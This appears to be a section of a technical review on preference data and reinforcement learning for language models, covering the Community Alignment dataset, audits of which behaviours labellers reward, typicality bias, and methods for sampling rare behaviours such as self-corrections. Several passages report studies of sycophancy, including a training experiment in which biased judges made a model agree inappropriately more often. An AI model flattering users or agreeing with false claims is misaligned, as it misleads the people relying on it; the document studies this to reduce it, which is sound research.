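Zhang and colleagues also used varied sets to collect human choices for a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, gathered in two waves during 2025. At the start of each conversation, people chose among Llama-3.3-70B's default answer and three varied ones. In later turns, all four answers came from a varied set. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and people explained their choice in 44 percent of them. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts,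 so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers.

The dataset also has gaps. Llama generated every candidate, so the dataset still lacks any kind of answer that Llama doesn't produce even when asked for diverse values. All participants needed some English, and 69 percent of those in India were men. People over 55 often struggled with the software. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total, but could not balance them by education.

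No independent group seems to have repeated the survey or the training experiments, although others have begun to use the data. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, criticise Community Alignment for covering few non-Western countries and for recording preferences between general chatbot answers, which reveal people's values only indirectly. In their alternative, a language model reads one person's answers to an international values survey and invents a prompt, a response that fits that person's values and another that conflicts with them. This guarantees a contrast in every pair, but the preferences are inferred from the survey answers, not from anyone choosing between the two responses.

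*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used the American comparisons to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. When users made invalid factual claims, people preferred the more agreeable response in 29.3 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.2 percent. The two responses were equally agreeable in the rest. When users made contested claims about themselves, people preferred the less agreeable response more often, by 34.5 to 20.2 percent.

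## Audits of what labellers see and prefer

Sampling a rare behaviour more often helps only if labellers choose it when they see it. We can check this in existing preference datasets by counting the pairs in which exactly one response shows the behaviour, and how often labellers preferred that response. Published audits report these figures, or enough data to calculate them, for three behaviours that many users would welcome: asking a clarifying question, expressing uncertainty, and disagreeing with a user who is wrong.

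### Frequencies and win rates

The simplest way to find a behaviour is to search for typical phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets for 105 expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". One of the datasets was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose between two replies from an assistant.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* audited about 42,000 interactions from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses. It used a language model to identify the claims in each user's message, assess whether they were valid, and flag responses that failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

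In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified behaviours from the preference data instead of choosing them in advance. They turned each response in a pair into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to represent the difference using a few of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

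The win rates in the table are calculated from the published differences. They cover only pairs in which the two responses differed, except in the row for uncertain wording.

| Behaviour | Dataset | Audit | How often it appeared | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a clarifying question instead of giving direct advice | HH-RLHF | Movva and colleagues | 24% of pairs differed | 46.5% |
| Expressing uncertainty or deflecting | HH-RLHF | Movva and colleagues | 23% of pairs differed | 43% |
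| Uncertain wording | Four datasets | Zhou and colleagues | 4.5% of chosen and 5.0% of rejected responses | 47% |
| Avoiding unwarranted agreement | HH-RLHF | *From Preference Data to Personalization* | 15% of pairs differed | 42% |
| Avoiding unwarranted agreement | Chatbot Arena | *From Preference Data to Personalization* | 20% of pairs differed | 45% |
| Avoiding unwarranted agreement | Community Alignment | *From Preference Data to Personalization* | 13% of pairs differed | 50% |

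These behaviours are all more common than one response in a thousand. In 24 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, one response asks a clarifying question and the other does not. If every response had the same chance of asking one, that chance would be about 14 percent. Labellers saw many examples and, in most rows, chose the alternative slightly more often. For these behaviours and datasets, the labels are therefore more likely than the sampling to be the obstacle.

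The audits were more likely to find common behaviours than rare ones, though. Movva and colleagues set their network to use an average of four of its 32 features per pair, so a feature appears in 12.5 percent of pairs on average, whatever the dataset contains. A behaviour that appears in one pair in a thousand would probably not get its own feature.

### Questions that lose to answers

A win rate of 46.5 percent doesn't show that labellers were wrong to vote against clarifying questions, because many prompts don't need one and an unnecessary question wastes the user's time. Labellers may still prefer questions where they are useful, even if the average over all prompts doesn't show it.

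Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75 percent of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that people disliked the topic because it had little to do with what they had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even in answers where it is relevant.

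Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual way of collecting labels discourages models from asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Labellers normally compare two possible next replies. One is a complete answer, perhaps based on a wrong guess about what the user meant, and the other is a clarifying question. The labeller chooses between them before seeing the later reply in which the clarifying question would be useful.

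In their alternative, double-turn labelling, each annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the model's next reply, and only then judges whether the exchange met their need. Suppose five people ask who won last year's football championship, of whom three mean association football and two mean American football. A direct answer about association football satisfies three of the five and scores 0.6. A clarifying question scores 1 if the model then answers all five correctly. If its follow-up answers are right only half the time, the question scores 0.5, and the direct answer is preferred. The label therefore depends on how well the model uses the user's reply as well as on the question. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage unnecessary questions.

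Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with simulated users on questions people had typed into Google. Annotators had judged about 56 percent of these questions ambiguous. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, double-turn labels improved F1, a measure of how well a model's answers match the accepted ones, by 4 to 5 percent over single-turn labels. They also made models about 3 percent more accurate at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. The models had first learned to ask from thousands of examples written by GPT-4, so the behaviour was already common when preference training began. The gain is evidence that labels based on later outcomes are better, but it remains a conjecture that human labellers undervalue clarifying questions.

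The design of *Is That Clear?* (2026), a user study, illustrates the delayed benefit of clarifying questions. Each recommendation involves several decisions with two options each. If the model asks about a decision, the recommendation follows the participant's answer; otherwise, it uses an option chosen at random. Asking therefore raises the chance of matching the participant's preference for that decision from 50 to 100 percent, but the improvement appears only in the next reply.

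Looking one reply ahead would not reveal every delayed benefit. A user who receives a payment schedule based on the wrong day count may thank the model and leave, then miss a payment weeks later. To credit a response that corrects the day count, the labeller would have to know about the error or follow the user long after the conversation.

### Uncertainty

The preference against uncertain wording in the four datasets is small. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47 percent of chosen responses and 5.02 percent of rejected ones. When Zhou and colleagues compared responses in pairs, labellers chose uncertain ones 9 percent less often than plain statements and 8 percent less often than ones that expressed certainty. They did not favour expressions of certainty over plain statements. The search could not distinguish justified uncertainty from unjustified uncertainty, and one of the four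 datasets is synthetic, so some labels may not reflect human choices.

A public reward model trained on these datasets penalised uncertainty much more heavily. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty. Under the usual model of preferences, these scores imply that labellers would choose a plain statement over an uncertain one 99.7 percent of the time. The test used short, formulaic responses, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary text, but the result suggests that a reward model can turn a slight preference among labellers into a heavy penalty.

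Zhou and colleagues showed in a trivia game that people benefit from well-placed uncertainty. Participants had to decide whether to rely on a model's answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements about 90 percent of the time, nearly as often as on expressions of certainty, and looked up about 90 percent of the uncertain answers. In the group whose model sounded uncertain only when it was wrong, participants made the right decision 97 percent of the time over 50 rounds. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and its accuracy was 76 percent in those rounds and only 86 percent afterwards. Each group had just 25 people, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth, but the result illustrates how honest uncertainty makes a model's other answers easier to trust, which is another benefit that a single comparison misses.

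Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or uncertainty in only 5 percent of answers. When instructed to express how certain they were, they did so in 65 percent, though most models then expressed certainty more often than doubt. Developers who sampled default answers would therefore get few examples of uncertainty, and labellers would slightly disfavour those few.

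The preference also varies between datasets. In the audit by Movva and colleagues, definitive, unqualified answers had a win rate 8 percentage points higher on Reddit. In PRISM, where people often discussed contentious topics, asserting definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, but declining to give any opinion lowered it by 14. The audit left out questions with objectively correct answers, so it provides little evidence about a model that declines to guess a fact. The preference against refusals was even stronger in Chatbot Arena, at 31 points, but it mostly concerns refusals of toxic requests, so it isn't evidence about guessing either.

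### Disagreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates warranted from unwarranted agreement, so it doesn't average over prompts that call for different replies. Labellers preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for responses that agreed with users who were right.

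When only one of two responses agreed inappropriately, the other won 42 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 45 percent in Chatbot Arena and about half the time in Community Alignment. Labellers were harsher on responses that strongly challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, these won only 26 percent of the time against responses that did not. Labellers therefore distinguish between good and bad disagreement, but not well enough for good disagreement to win more than about half the time.

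These averages hide large differences. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response was ahead by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but behind by 2.3 in Community Alignment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* attributes such contrasts partly to the labelling instructions and the people involved. Smitha Milli, who helped create Community Alignment, also worked on this audit, so an independent check would be useful.

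The grader is another source of uncertainty. It matched human judgements on about 92 percent of test examples. But when three models graded the same responses, they flagged between 31 and 42 percent for inappropriate agreement, and any two models agreed on only 71 to 78 percent of responses. Random grading errors would pull the win rates towards 50 percent, so the true preference against warranted disagreement may be stronger than the table shows.

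None of these audits measured how often an assistant withdraws its own earlier answer without being asked, and nobody seems to have published that frequency for a preference dataset. Disagreeing with a user is the nearest substitute, but labellers might react differently to a model that admits its own mistake.

### A preference for the familiar

Labellers may also rate a rare response lower simply because it is unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and link it to psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They tested for it on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more probable under a pre-trained model.

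The paper models this as

reward = true usefulness + alpha × log(reference probability),

leaving out a noise term. Its estimate of alpha is 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pre-trained model supplies the probabilities. Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal quality, however. A clearly written response could be both more probable and more useful, in which case alpha would include some real merit.

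Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + alpha / beta) × exp(true usefulness / beta).

If alpha and beta are both 0.1, the exponent is 2. Suppose for simplicity that a correction and a plain schedule each have only one wording. Training treats a correction that starts with a probability of one in a thousand almost as if it had started at one in a million. If the correction's true usefulness is 1.4 higher than the schedule's, its probability would rise to about 55 percent, instead of the 99.9 percent it would reach with unbiased labels. A reward model that fit the labels perfectly would not prevent this, because it would reproduce their bias.

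The likely size of the effect is unclear because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated alpha from log probabilities per token, while the theory uses the log probability of the full reply. If one of two equally useful 100-token replies is a thousand times less likely than the other, their log probabilities differ by only 0.07 per token. With alpha at 0.57, labellers would then choose the more typical reply 51 percent of the time. If the same alpha applied to the log probability of the full reply, they would choose it 98 percent of the time. The measurement directly supports only the smaller effect.

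Collecting more labels with the same bias would only measure that bias more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as preference data grows. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's responses either less or more varied than the target, so not every stage of training necessarily reduces variety.

### More samples of a losing behaviour

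If labellers usually prefer the alternative to a desirable behaviour, sampling the behaviour more often increases the surplus of labels against it. Suppose every prompt calls for a correction, and corrections win 43 percent of their comparisons, the same rate as uncertainty in HH-RLHF. If the model corrects with probability 0.001, a dataset of 50,000 pairs would have about 100 in which only one response makes the correction, and these would give 14 more labels against correcting than for it. At a probability of 0.1, there would be 9,000 such pairs and 1,260 more labels against than for.

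Even a slight preference can matter if training follows it closely. A win rate of 43 percent corresponds to a reward disadvantage of 0.28. With beta at 0.1, the best policy would cut the behaviour's odds by a factor of about 17, taking it from 10 percent of replies to 0.7 percent.

Real training may not follow this calculation. An audit can show how often a feature appears and whether responses with it tend to be preferred, but not whether the feature caused the choice or what a model will learn from it. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies the real reason for a preference. Training can also shift a model away from the labelled preference. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO made refusals less common even though the judge had marked them as better.

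*From Preference Data to Personalization* did not train models on the human labels it audited, but a separate experiment shows how a biased judge can affect the model being trained. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, a language model wrote two sets of grading instructions, one emphasising the value and one favouring its opposite. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO under each set.

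After ten steps, models trained to please the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to please the second. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. All the training used fresh samples, so continued sampling strengthened the bias instead of correcting it. The final rates were 39.9 and 36.9 percent, a modest difference given that the researchers had selected the values to produce a gap. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

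Changing the labels can reverse a learned preference. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest contrast between refusing and complying, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model trained on the original data picked the right response on only 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. Training on the corrected data raised this to 46.2 percent, with little change in other areas. They tested only the reward model, so the result doesn't show how a model trained with that reward would behave.

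### Responses that never reach a labeller

A behaviour can also disappear between sampling and labelling. Suppose a developer samples 16 replies to the request for a payment schedule, and one of them corrects the day count. To save labellers' time, a reward model selects the four replies it scores highest. A random choice of four would include the correction a quarter of the time. A reward model that penalises expressions of uncertainty as heavily as the one Zhou and colleagues tested might remove every correction that begins "I'm not sure my earlier figure was right", and labellers would have no chance to show that they disagreed with its scores.

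Pair selection can discard responses even after people have judged them. PRISM's participants rated responses from up to four models at the start of a conversation, but when Movva and colleagues estimated preferences, they kept only the best and worst in each set and treated the rest as ties. This gives clear labels but, like the rule in *OffSeeker*, drops the middle-ranked responses. If one of four responses contained a correction and its rank were random, the rule would drop it half the time.

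Selection rules can also favour unusual responses. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps responses that are rare but high in quality. This still depends on how quality is measured, so if a reward model gives corrections low scores, the filter would exclude them however rare they are.

There is little direct evidence of how much filtering removes. A finished dataset doesn't show what was removed, so a developer would have to count examples of the behaviour before and after each filtering step. Nobody seems to have published such counts for clarifying questions, expressions of uncertainty or corrections.

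## Experiments on changing what gets sampled

A developer whose samples contain too few corrections can select unusual replies, take replies from other sources, choose prompts on which the model corrects itself more often, or instruct the model to check its earlier answers. Each method changes the distribution that the training data comes from. The trained model must then correct itself when users send ordinary prompts, without that help.

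### What an instruction adds

Suppose the model corrects the day count in one reply out of a million, and a system prompt telling it to check its earlier figures raises this to 20 percent. Without the instruction, the expected number of pairs with exactly one correction among 50,000 pairs of replies would be 0.1. If both replies in each pair were sampled with the instruction, it would be 50,000 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16,000. Pairing each instructed reply with an ordinary one would give about 10,000, but each of those pairs would compare a correction with what the model usually writes. Tang and colleagues had more success with datasets that included the starting model's own responses.

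Labellers should judge the replies as answers to the original conversation, in which nobody asked for a check. If labellers prefer the correction in 70 percent of the 16,000 pairs, there will be 6,400 more labels for correcting than against it. If they prefer it in only 43 percent, the rate for expressions of uncertainty in HH-RLHF, there will be 2,240 more labels against correcting than for it.

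Instructions can also leave traces in the sampled replies. A reply that begins "As instructed, I checked the earlier figure" would confuse a user who gave no instruction, and a model trained on it could learn the phrase without learning to check.

### Removing the instruction

The instruction changes the model's distribution of replies. The sentence "I gave you the wrong figure earlier" might have a probability of one in 100 with the instruction and one in 20 million without it. A reply containing that sentence, sampled with the instruction, is on-policy for the instructed prompt. If the developer then deletes the instruction and trains the model to give that reply to the ordinary prompt, the reply is off-policy.

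This matters for reinforcement learning because algorithms such as GRPO estimate how to raise the average reward on a prompt, and that average depends on how often the model writes each reply. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which is also used to estimate rare rates. It multiplies each reply's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the ordinary prompt to its probability under the instructed one.

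In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) prove that if the behaviour has probability p without help and q with it, the weights average p/q for replies that show it and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for the rest. Here the averages are 0.000005 and 1.25. A mixed pair contains one reply of each kind, so the 16,000 pairs count as 16,000 × 0.000005 × 1.25 = 0.1 pairs, the same as without the instruction. The developer only gets the evidence more steadily, with a tiny amount from every batch, whereas ordinary sampling would give nothing for a long time and then a lot at once.

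Agrawal and colleagues stress that the weights also increase the penalty on failures, so the model can learn even when p is close to zero. On average, however, the terms for successes and failures add up to the same update as ordinary sampling, and that update is proportional to p.

Their actual algorithm weights each token separately. If a correction is rare because its opening words are unlikely, those words would get a weight near 0.000005, while the rest of the sentence would get a weight near 1. The model would learn how to finish a correction but would hardly ever start one.

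Leaving out the weights is also risky. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on guided responses as if it had written them without guidance, the gradients grew sharply and the reward collapsed.

Preference labels are easier to reuse because a labeller's preference for a correction over a plain schedule remains valid whichever prompt produced the two replies. DPO can therefore use all 16,000 pairs without importance weights, provided it calculates every probability under the ordinary prompt. Another option is supervised fine-tuning on the instructed replies with the instruction removed. The table shows how common corrections would be in the ideal case, with beta set to 0.1 for DPO.

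| Use of the instructed replies | Corrections without the instruction |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting, before any reward | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| DPO, if 70 percent of labellers prefer corrections | 0.5% |
| DPO, if 80 percent of labellers prefer corrections | 51% |
| Imitating every instructed reply | 20% |
| Imitating only the replies with a correction | 100% |

The training method and the labels therefore mostly determine how much of the behaviour survives. Real training would fall short of these figures, and using DPO on replies the model would rarely write also risks the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe.

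### Five instructions for mathematics

*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with imitation. The model wrote eight responses to each mathematics problem, five with a different instruction each and three with none. One instruction was to look for a symmetry in the problem. Two Claude models generated candidate instructions, and the researchers kept a set of five that together helped a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve a wide range of training problems. They used the same five instructions for every problem, so the instructions contained no information about the answers.

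Each update had two parts. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers under the prompt that had produced them, so it needed no importance weights. Self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate its own output from a different context, then made those answers more likely under the ordinary prompt.

Dilkes and colleagues tested the trained models without instructions on five mathematics benchmarks. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 25.6 percent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 24.4 percent after training with the *DAPO* recipe alone. Based on five runs, the 95 percent interval for the gain was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Without self-distillation, the gain was about half a point and the interval included zero. In a single run, training the model to imitate wrong responses as well as correct ones left its score 12.9 percent below *DAPO*'s, so filtering was essential.

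The 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with instructions (34.5 percent) than without them (36.1 percent). Dilkes and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how the instructions affected them before training. The instructions raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 51.2 to 54.4 percent but lowered the larger model's from 63.3 to 55.8 percent. More than a fifth of the larger model's responses ran past the length limit, which may have hidden some of its ability. A developer could cheaply test the instructions before paying for training by comparing pass@k with and without them.

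Even for the smaller model, these instructions were far weaker than the one in the payment schedule example. After training, the model's pass@256 without instructions had fallen to 47.5 percent. The method made some correct answers more common but did not widen the range of problems the model could solve without help.

Training required only one additional pass through the model per update and no additional responses. But somebody must still think of a useful instruction. Generic instructions might make this easier. For example, telling a model to mention anything the user would want to know could produce corrections the developer had never thought of. Dilkes and colleagues tested only instructions for mathematics.

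### Solutions from a stronger model

If no instruction produces the behaviour, another model or a person may be able to supply examples. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a method called LUFFY, using groups of eight responses. The model in training wrote seven, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote one. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group average. DeepSeek-R1's response has an advantage of 0.875 if it alone is correct and zero if all eight are correct, so the model in training imitates it most on problems it can't yet solve itself.

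LUFFY scored an average of 6.4 points higher than earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics benchmarks. It also improved Llama 3.1 8B on training problems that were too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning, which worked only on a simplified set of problems.

The first version learned little from the most unfamiliar parts of the borrowed solutions. Its push on each token was proportional to the model's current probability for that token, so it mainly reinforced tokens that were already likely, and the model's responses quickly became less varied. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the probability π in the objective with

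π / (π + 0.1),

which gives unlikely tokens more influence. The table uses their formulas to calculate the maximum push on a token's score, for an advantage of 1. Supervised fine-tuning is included for comparison.

| Token's current probability | Supervised fine-tuning | LUFFY, first version | LUFFY, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
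| 0.000001 | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

The change strengthens the push on very unlikely tokens by a factor of up to ten. That helps with a token whose probability is one in a thousand, but a correction that depends on a one-in-a-million token would still barely become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, so it can teach them much faster, but it also pulls the model further from its usual way of writing.

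LUFFY's weights are not true importance weights either, because Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability for every token to 1 instead of calculating it. This lets a developer use existing solutions from any source.

### Partial solutions

A developer can also show the model the beginning of a good response and let it write the rest. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, call their version PrefixRL. They add the first part of a correct solution to the problem. The model continues from there, and reinforcement learning trains it only on the text it wrote. In their examples, the model's success rate stayed near zero until the given part included a key idea, and then jumped.

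Most of the solutions used in PrefixRL came from sampling the starting model until it succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so a one-in-a-million solution would take a million attempts. Once the developer has the solution, its rarity matters much less. In the theorem for PrefixRL, the number of updates grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so a solution that took a million attempts needs about twice as many updates as one that took a thousand.

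Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with a baseline that used supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions and then reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, counting the initial search, and its final accuracy on the training problems was more than three times as high. Training only on problems that came with a partial solution also improved performance on the original problems. In the baseline, the model's responses became less varied after supervised fine-tuning, and pass@64 fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

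In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and gave it the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which it could succeed at least once. Half of the hard training prompts included this help. The table shows success rates in percent, always without help. The model already solved the easier problems in the last three rows about 30 percent of the time.

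| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 |
| Reinforcement learning on 256 hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 |
| The same with partial solutions | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 33.89 |
| Fine-tuning on human openings that the model completed | 5.14 | 24.50 | 38.12 |
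| Reinforcement learning on 256 hard and 256 easier problems | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 |
| Reinforcement learning on 256 hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 |
| The same with partial solutions | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 |

Imitating full human solutions caused forgetting, lowering the model's AIME score from 48 to 34 percent. Qu and colleagues found that long fine-tuning made the model memorise the solutions, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one. They also tried LUFFY with human solutions but couldn't get it to train stably on these problems.

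Partial solutions helped, but ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone accounted for most of the rise in pass@1. The model's success rate on these problems was also above zero before training. A problem with a true success rate of 0.57 percent would still produce no success in 128 attempts 48 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about successes that occur a few times in a thousand attempts than about those that occur once in a million.

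The wording of the instruction affected how well the model learned to work without a partial solution. The usual instruction was to study the partial solution and continue from it. When Qu and colleagues forbade the model to repeat or refer to any of the given steps, it did better with a partial solution but worse without one. They suggest that going back over the early steps lets the model practise reasoning that it could also reach by itself.

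This would be a problem for the payment schedule. If the developer supplies the opening "I need to correct an earlier figure", the model only has to finish the sentence, and training leaves out the rare decision to begin it. A better opening might list how many days fall in each month and stop there, so the model still has to notice and mention the error.

### Better on benchmarks, worse on the hard problems

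Agrawal and colleagues compared *POPE*'s method, which trains the model on the guided prompt, with their own, which uses importance weights to train it for the ordinary prompt. For the largest model, the hard problems were 595 that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The researchers selected a separate set for each smaller model in the same way. The table gives pass@1 without help, in percent.

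| Model and test | Ordinary GRPO | *POPE*'s approach | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, hard training problems | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 7 billion, average of three benchmarks | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 3 billion, hard training problems | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 billion, average of three benchmarks | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 1.5 billion, hard training problems | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 billion, average of three benchmarks | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

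Importance weights gave the best benchmark average at every model size, and Agrawal and colleagues present this as evidence for their method. But on the hard training problems, *POPE*'s approach beat the weighted method at every size, and with 3 billion parameters the weighted method hardly improved on ordinary GRPO. One would expect this, because the weights shrink the credit for successes the model would rarely have achieved alone. The results for the two smaller models come from single runs. For a developer who wants to make one particular rare behaviour common, the results on the hard problems are more relevant than the benchmarks.

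### Novelty in the model's representations

A developer who can neither describe the missing behaviour nor supply an example can search for replies that differ from the usual ones. Making the choice of each token more random doesn't work well. When Qu and colleagues rewarded this randomness, it grew out of control without making any more of the hard problems solvable.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty in the model's internal activity instead. They average the activity of the last layer over all the tokens in a response and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The novelty of a response is

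hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the responses already chosen,

and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when h points in a direction that the earlier responses didn't cover.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each response is represented by two numbers, λ is 1, and nine plain schedules all have the vector (1, 0). A tenth plain schedule would score 0.1, and a reply at (0, 1) would score 1. But a correction may take up only one sentence of a long schedule. If averaging over the tokens puts a schedule containing one at (0.9, 0.3), it scores only 0.17, and a schedule in an unusual layout could easily score higher.

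In the main test, each model wrote a large pool of responses, and the method selected a few for an automatic check. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method was over 50 percent more efficient than random selection at finding correct answers on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. It helped most with strong models and hard questions. With the weakest models it made no difference or did harm, probably because their representations were worse. It also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, where many responses were novel only because they were incoherent.

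Selecting replies for novelty can reduce how many a labeller has to read, but it doesn't reduce how many the model has to generate. Suppose the model writes 2,048 replies to the payment schedule prompt and a labeller can read four. If corrections occur once in a thousand replies, four random replies include one 0.4 percent of the time. The full pool includes one 87 percent of the time, so a perfect measure of novelty could raise the labeller's chance of seeing a correction to that level. If corrections occur once in a million replies, the pool contains one only 0.2 percent of the time, and no selection method can find a correction when the pool has none.

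Tuyls and colleagues report their largest gain on protein sequences. Real checks require laboratory work, so they used computer predictions instead. On average, they needed 6.7 selected sequences to find a plausible one, compared with 240.3 chosen at random. They also tried raising the novelty of each response as it was being written, which avoids the large pool, but this did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 500 attempts.

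In reinforcement learning, adding the novelty score to the reward for a correct answer produced a model whose pass@80 on AIME 2024 matched the pass@256 of a model trained with standard GRPO. With only a few attempts per problem, the bonus helped little and sometimes made results slightly worse. It is therefore more useful for finding rare successes than for getting the best single answer.

With an automatic check, a strange wrong answer earns at most the bonus. Preference training relies instead on a reward model, which may misjudge unfamiliar text. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage novelty in domains without an automatic check without also encouraging the model to exploit errors in the reward. XPO's optimism raises the same concern, although fresh labels can correct those errors.

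### Prompts of middling difficulty

If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the chance that a pair of samples contains exactly one success is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Developers can therefore get more of these mixed pairs from the same number of samples by choosing prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A prompt with a correction rate of 10 percent, for example, gives a mixed pair 18 percent of the time.

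The *POPE* table shows a drawback of this approach. As Qu and colleagues added easier problems, the AIME score after reinforcement learning rose from 50 to 57 and then 62 percent, while success on the hard problems fell from 13.6 to 8.2 and then 2.2 percent. Part of the fall may reflect the hard problems' smaller share of the training data, since they made up only a fifth of the largest mixture. But in a simpler test with one hard and one easy problem, adding an unrelated easy problem also greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while adding a closely related easy problem helped slightly.

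Filtering out prompts on which every attempt fails, as *DAPO* does, can discard much of a dataset. Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used mathematics collection when given 32 attempts at each. A filter based on those attempts would remove more than half the collection.

Partial solutions make hard prompts easier instead of dropping them. In the table, they restored success on the hard problems to 14 percent even with 1,000 easier problems in the mixture. Agrawal and colleagues tested adjusting the amount of help during training. In their adaptive version, the model first tried each problem without help, then received longer and longer openings of a solution until an attempt succeeded. This required up to five additional sets of attempts per problem, but the model averaged 30.8 percent on the benchmarks, slightly below the 31.7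 percent for openings chosen once at the start.

For the day count, the developer would look for conversations that make corrections more likely, perhaps because the user remarks that the total looks odd. Searching for them at random could take many samples. If one prompt in 100,000 has a correction rate of 10 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, the average rate is one in a million. Sampling sixteen replies to each of 100,000 prompts would take 1.6 million samples and cover one suitable prompt on average, with a 19 percent chance that none of the sixteen replies to that prompt contains a correction. Writing suitable conversations takes fewer samples, but it risks teaching a shortcut, as some of Prakash and Buvanesh's easier network puzzles did.

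### Tests on alignment behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics. The best evidence that an alignment behaviour can persist without the prompt that produced it comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues. They trained models on sets of responses generated with a prompt for diverse values, and the models then gave traditional answers to ordinary prompts more often. Such answers were scarce before training, but far more common than one in a million.

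Context distillation is an older precedent. Dilkes and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues improved a model's alignment by placing a long prompt before each conversation, then trained the model to match its own prompted output without the prompt. The trained model did as well on alignment as the prompted one. The method copies the prompted model's behaviour as a whole and uses no reward or preference labels, so it can't select only the good replies.

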